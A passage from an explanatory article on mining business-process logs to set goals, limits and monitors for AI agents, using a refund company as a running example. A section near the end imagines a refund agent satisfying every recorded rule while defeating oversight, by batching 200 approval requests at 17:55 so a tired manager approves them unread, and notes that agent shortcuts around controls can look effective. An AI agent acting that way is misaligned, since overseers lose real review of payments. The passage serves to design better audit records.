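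Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a broad class of data, the learned rewards could take almost any value wherever the probabilities in the new environment differ from those in the old one.

The same paper also contains the best reply, which is that an agent often doesn't need the exact goal. Let *R\** be the true reward function and *R′* the learned one. The function *f* gives the data that a reward function would produce, and *g* gives the behaviour the company wants to compute from it. The data are good enough if, for every such pair:

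*f(R′) = f(R\*) implies g(R′) = g(R\*)*

Any goal that explains the data will do, as long as all such goals lead to the same behaviour. This condition holds for a lot of routine work. If the agent handles the same refunds in the same circumstances as the clerks, it doesn't matter which of the matching goals it has. But agents often work differently from people, for example by writing code, and a company may give them tools that its clerks never had.

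The proofs also assume unlimited data and an expert whose choices follow a known pattern. A company has neither, so its uncertainty about the goal is probably greater. Demonstrations from several environments or experts can narrow the possible goals, according to work reviewed in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025). If one branch of the refund company used a less reliable bank, its clerks' efforts to avoid bounced transfers would rule out the absurd goal.

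Researchers have tried to mine people's intentions from logs since at least 2013, for example in *Intention-Oriented Process Model Discovery from Incident Management Event Logs* (2015). Calegari and Amyot instead write the goals first. Their model for traffic fines lists five ways to resolve a case: paying on time, paying late, an administrative appeal, an appeal to a judge and forced collection. A language model then assigns each variant to one of the five, or to none. For comparison, the same language model also creates its own categories from descriptions of the variants, without seeing the goals.

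The two groupings had little in common. On a scale where 1 means identical and about 0 means unrelated, their agreement averaged between 0.17 and 0.30 for the study's three public logs, while repeated runs with the same goals agreed at 0.51 to 0.88. The goals may not explain the whole difference, because the two conditions also used different instructions for assigning variants. The effect was also much smaller for common cases, with agreement of 0.91 when the traffic fine variants were weighted by their number of cases.

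A written goal can be incomplete too. In 120 traffic fine variants, the driver appealed but the case ended in payment or collection. The goal model didn't specify whether the appeal or the ending should determine the category, and across five identical runs the language model classified between 42 and 74 of these variants as appeals. No expert in traffic fines had reviewed the goals.

### Putting goals into the model

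Calvanese and colleagues want organisations to give agents explicit goals and limit the agents' freedom with a frame, a set of rules and restrictions that can change over time. A frame can apply to one type of agent, a process or the whole organisation. For example, a company might turn an overall spending limit into a smaller limit for each agent. Their manifesto, a research programme, leaves open how to find out what belongs in a frame, when an agent should return control to a person, and who is liable if something goes wrong.

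De Giacomo and colleagues supply the mathematics. They define an agentic process as a combination of three things:

*agentic process = (Γ, A, G)*

Here Γ is the process specification, which determines the permitted traces. *A* is the set of agents, human or artificial, each with a set of strategies. A strategy is a plan that determines the agent's next action after every possible history. *G* contains a goal for each agent, which is the set of traces that count as success. Ordinary process models have only Γ.

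Specifying a goal separately from the process lets a program detect mistakes that break no process rule. For example, an agent might check an order and then decline a 60-euro refund to which the customer is entitled. The process allows a refusal after a check. But if the agent's goal is that entitled customers get their money, declining is not part of any strategy that guarantees this goal. The program can therefore flag the refusal and attribute the mistake to the agent's last action. This requires information about whether the customer was entitled to the refund, which somebody has to establish.

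The paper shows that when a single controller directs all the agents, the time to build the monitor for such a check grows, in the worst case, doubly exponentially with the length of the rules and goals. This growth is roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which is more than four billion for *n* = 5. Once the monitor is built, the time to check a run grows only in proportion to the run's length. A company would therefore do the slow computation when it changes its rules, and the checks made while the agent works would be fast.

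The researchers point out that worst cases often differ from those that occur in practice, but they haven't implemented the method. The method also assumes that every agent sees everything that has happened so far, which would be untrue if a manager agreed to a refund by phone. It takes the goals as input, so the refund manager would still have to write them.

### Results of actions that nobody took

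Managers approved all 27 large refunds in the log, and it records no refusals. The approval step may still be needed, because clerks may have submitted only sound requests, knowing a manager would look at them. To find out, an analyst would need large refunds that nobody had to approve, and the log has none. Likewise, the log has no data on the results of a new action, such as letting the agent offer a voucher instead of money, if no clerk ever tried it.

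Researchers in prescriptive process monitoring, which recommends actions for cases in progress, try to estimate these missing results, usually from cases in which somebody took a different action. The estimates can be wrong because staff don't choose actions at random. If clerks ask for a second opinion only on suspicious refunds, those refunds may turn out badly more often than others even if the second opinions help.

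In *SimBank*, De Moor, Weytjens and colleagues (2025) measured how misleading such estimates can be. They built a simulated bank that handles loan applications and wrote all its rules, so they could compute the true result of every possible action in a case. One decision was when to contact headquarters. Doing so is expensive and causes delays, but skipping it cancels the application. The researchers trained several methods to choose the best moment, then compared the true change in profit with the estimate from RealCause, a widely used program that learns from a log to generate missing outcomes.

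The table shows the change in profit relative to the bank's existing policy, so 0.691 means 69.1% more profit. The simulated staff acted at random in one log, while 99.9% of cases in the other followed the bank's policy, which makes the second log much more like a real one.

| Way of choosing the moment | Random log, true | Random log, estimated | Policy log, true | Policy log, estimated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
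| At random | −0.235 | −0.230 | −0.235 | 0.091 |
| Standard learning method | 0.691 | 0.619 | 0.053 | −0.008 |
| Learning method that uses RealCause | 0.565 | 0.457 | 0.198 | 2.249 |

With the random log, RealCause ranked the three options correctly. With the policy log, it rated random choice above the standard method, although random choice would have cost the bank almost a quarter of its profit. It also overestimated the gain from the method that used RealCause by a factor of eleven. The estimates varied widely across the five runs, so the reversed ranking may be partly due to chance, but a company couldn't base decisions on such unstable estimates anyway.

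However, with 100,000 cases, the standard method did about as well when 95% of them followed the bank's policy as when none did. A fairly small number of random decisions can therefore make a large log much more informative. The refund company could waive approval for a random one in twenty refunds between 100 and 150 euros, then examine those refunds afterwards. Doing this with refunds of 5,000 euros would probably be too risky.

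In *ProCause*, De Moor, Weytjens and De Smedt (2025) tried to improve the estimates by averaging three ways of generating outcomes. This was the most reliable option overall in the simulated bank. But when the methods had to choose the right time to contact headquarters, their estimated ranking agreed only weakly with the true one. On two real loan logs, at least one of ProCause's two versions generated data that resembled the recorded data in each statistical test. This is limited support, because the recorded data cover only the actions the bank took. De Moor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how accurate the generated outcomes are for the actions it did not take.

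ProCause also relies on strong assumptions, including positivity, which requires that every kind of case has some chance of receiving each action. Every large refund in the refund log has an approval, so the log contains no evidence that a large refund had any chance of going without one.

The best argument for using logs is that they sometimes contain an accidental experiment. Refunds of 95 and 105 euros are probably much alike, except that only the larger ones need a manager's approval. If an auditor finds more mistakes among the smaller ones, the approval step probably prevents some mistakes. A real company would need many more than 100 cases for this comparison, and it would learn little about refunds far above the approval limit.

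### When agents write the next log

Suppose the company bases its agent's limits on the mined model that allows late approvals, and the agent always pays first because this is faster. After the agent handles 100 large refunds, the share of large refunds approved before payment falls from 78% (21 of 27) to 17% (21 of 127). Anyone who mines the log again will find that late approval is normal practice.

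If a runtime check makes the agent get approval first, the share of cases that follow the approval rule rises to 121 of 127, or 95%. The rule then passes the 0.9 confidence threshold, which it failed when only clerks did the work. But this is circular, because the added cases show only that the check works.

Dumas and colleagues build this loop into their design for agent-based process management, in which actions produce new process data for later decisions. Calvanese and colleagues describe a similar cycle, in which agents' workarounds for single cases can become permanent changes to the process if they keep proving effective. This is useful when an agent finds a better method, but a shortcut around a control can also look effective. People also adapt, as Yang and colleagues point out, so the parts of the log that come from employees and business partners will change too.

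Recording who did what lets an analyst leave out the agent's events before mining new rules. The log format in *Agent Behavior Mining* includes the agent's name, the arguments of each tool call and the agent's stated reasoning. Agent logs may be more complete than human ones because they also record lookups.

Separating the two kinds of case doesn't recreate the old human log, however. The refund specification sends missing orders, deaths and disputed refusals to clerks, so after a year the clerks' cases would be mostly unusual. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that when several agents share a task, no single log captures the whole decision.

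An agent can also satisfy every recorded rule and still defeat the rules' purpose. In the travel expense example, customer-facing trips go to an expense handler who checks the documents, while internal trips go to the manager. The traveller states which kind of trip it was, and the process can't verify this. De Giacomo and colleagues show that if all three people pursue their own goals and expect the others to do the same, the traveller labels well-documented trips as customer-facing and poorly documented ones as internal. A conformance check would find no deviation, because every step follows the model.

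The refund agent could do something similar without intending to deceive anyone. It might save up its approval requests and send 200 at 17:55, when a manager who wants to go home may approve them all without reading them. Each payment would then have an earlier approval for the right refund and amount, but nobody would have considered whether the refunds were justified.

Better records would make this easier to detect. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a standard from OWASP, a software security organisation, that requires audit logs to include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the decision. An auditor could then see that one manager had approved 200 refunds in five minutes. The paper also points out that the EU's AI Act treats logging and human oversight of high-risk systems as separate duties. This distinction is useful even though the duties did not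 yet apply in October 2026 and a refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system.

Clerks exploit loopholes too, so this is no reason to give up recorded rules. But the company needs some evidence from a source other than the agent. For example, someone could re-examine a random sample of refunds by hand and compare the results with the log.

### What evidence an action needs

In their agenda for governed action, Yang and colleagues ask what process mining would have to deliver before an agent could act on it. They propose four "artifacts", by which they mean data structures or task specifications that people can inspect:

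- The representation describes the current state as a network of objects, events, people and policies, including uncertain labels and missing links.
- The evidence covers the likely effects of a proposed action, and separates what is known from what is assumed or unsupported.
- The governance record lists the tools and data behind a recommendation, the privacy rules and the person or body that authorised the action.
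- The evaluation consists of test tasks in which the right answer may be to act, defer, ask for approval or refuse.

Every estimate of an action's effects would also have an evidence grade. The table shows how the six grades apply to a proposal to raise the refund company's approval limit from 100 to 150 euros.

| Grade | Possible evidence for the higher limit |
|---|---|
| Historical association | Past refunds between 100 and 150 euros caused few problems |
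| Adjusted observational estimate | The same holds after allowing for differences in products and clerks |
| Quasi-experimental support | Refunds just below the current limit have no more mistakes than those just above it |
| Expert assumption | The refund manager expects few extra mistakes |
| Generator-only conjecture | A program that generates artificial cases predicts few extra mistakes |
| Verified intervention | The company tried the higher limit and measured the result |

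The labels would stop a company from mistaking a pattern in its log for the result of a trial. But the paper doesn't specify which grade is sufficient for which action, or whether a manager's judgment should count for more than a simulation. Somebody would have to decide both questions separately for a five-euro refund and a 5,000-euro one.

The main argument for counting refusal as a correct answer is that if a benchmark gives points only for completed actions, an agent that guesses can never do worse than one that stops. Yang and colleagues want an agent to refuse when the log contains too few relevant events, when nobody has authorised the action, or when the action would shift an unacceptable risk to someone else. They also want results to include the improvement over current practice, so an agent that refused everything would score badly.

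The paper outlines a public benchmark of such tasks, called E2A-Bench, but it is a proposal and contains no experiments. It is still unknown whether grading evidence or giving credit for refusals would lead to better decisions.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

Written rules are also incomplete, which is the best argument for mining. The refund company's policy document requires approval for large refunds but omits the order check, which the analyst found in the log. Nakayama and colleagues found similar gaps in the written procedures they revised for agents.

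Calvanese and colleagues say that older systems scatter business rules across diagrams, scripts and the habits of employees. Some organisations have no readable list of who may do what. *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* notes that the access policy may exist only in program code, or may not be enforced by any software. In such cases, a log can be one of the few places to start.

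Logs can also correct errors in people's memories, such as the nonexistent step the expert at UWV described. A refund manager who is sure that clerks always check the order would have to explain the three cases without a recorded check.

### Where else to look

The company can fill many of the gaps from other sources, though none of them covers everything.

| What the log lacks | Policy documents | Interviews | Access rights | Simulation |
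|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Formal rules, and whether they apply to agents | Exceptions that managers knowingly accept | Who can currently pay or approve | Nothing |
| Purpose | The official reason for a rule | Which aim comes first when speed and accuracy conflict | Very little | Situations in which two possible goals lead to different actions |
| Results of untried actions | Dangers that led to a rule | Mistakes and near misses that nobody recorded | Actions that the system would block anyway | Estimated effects under stated assumptions |
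| Changes caused by agents | Who must review the rules, and when | Whether managers still read what they approve | Limits that the agent can't change itself | Ways in which agents and staff might adapt |

Access rights need the most careful reading because they show what the software lets somebody do, which may be far more than the company wants. If every clerk's account can change bank details because nobody ever restricted it, an agent with a copy of that account can change them too. Policy documents may be out of date, and a manager asked how refunds work may describe how they should work instead.

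Simulation can test actions that would be too risky to try in practice, but it can't supply knowledge that its builders lack. Simulators that learn from a log usually reproduce the policy behind it, as De Moor and colleagues point out, so they are unreliable for actions that depart from past practice. A simulator with hand-written rules avoids this problem but may be unrealistic. SimBank, for instance, doesn't model loan defaults and treats applications as independent of one another.

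To simulate refunds without a manager's approval, the company would need to know how many more false claims customers would make and how many more mistakes clerks would let through. The log contains neither figure. The company could run the simulation with a range of plausible values. If the approval step pays for itself at all of them, the company can keep it without knowing the exact numbers. If the answer depends on which values it uses, the company could next run a small trial with low-value refunds.
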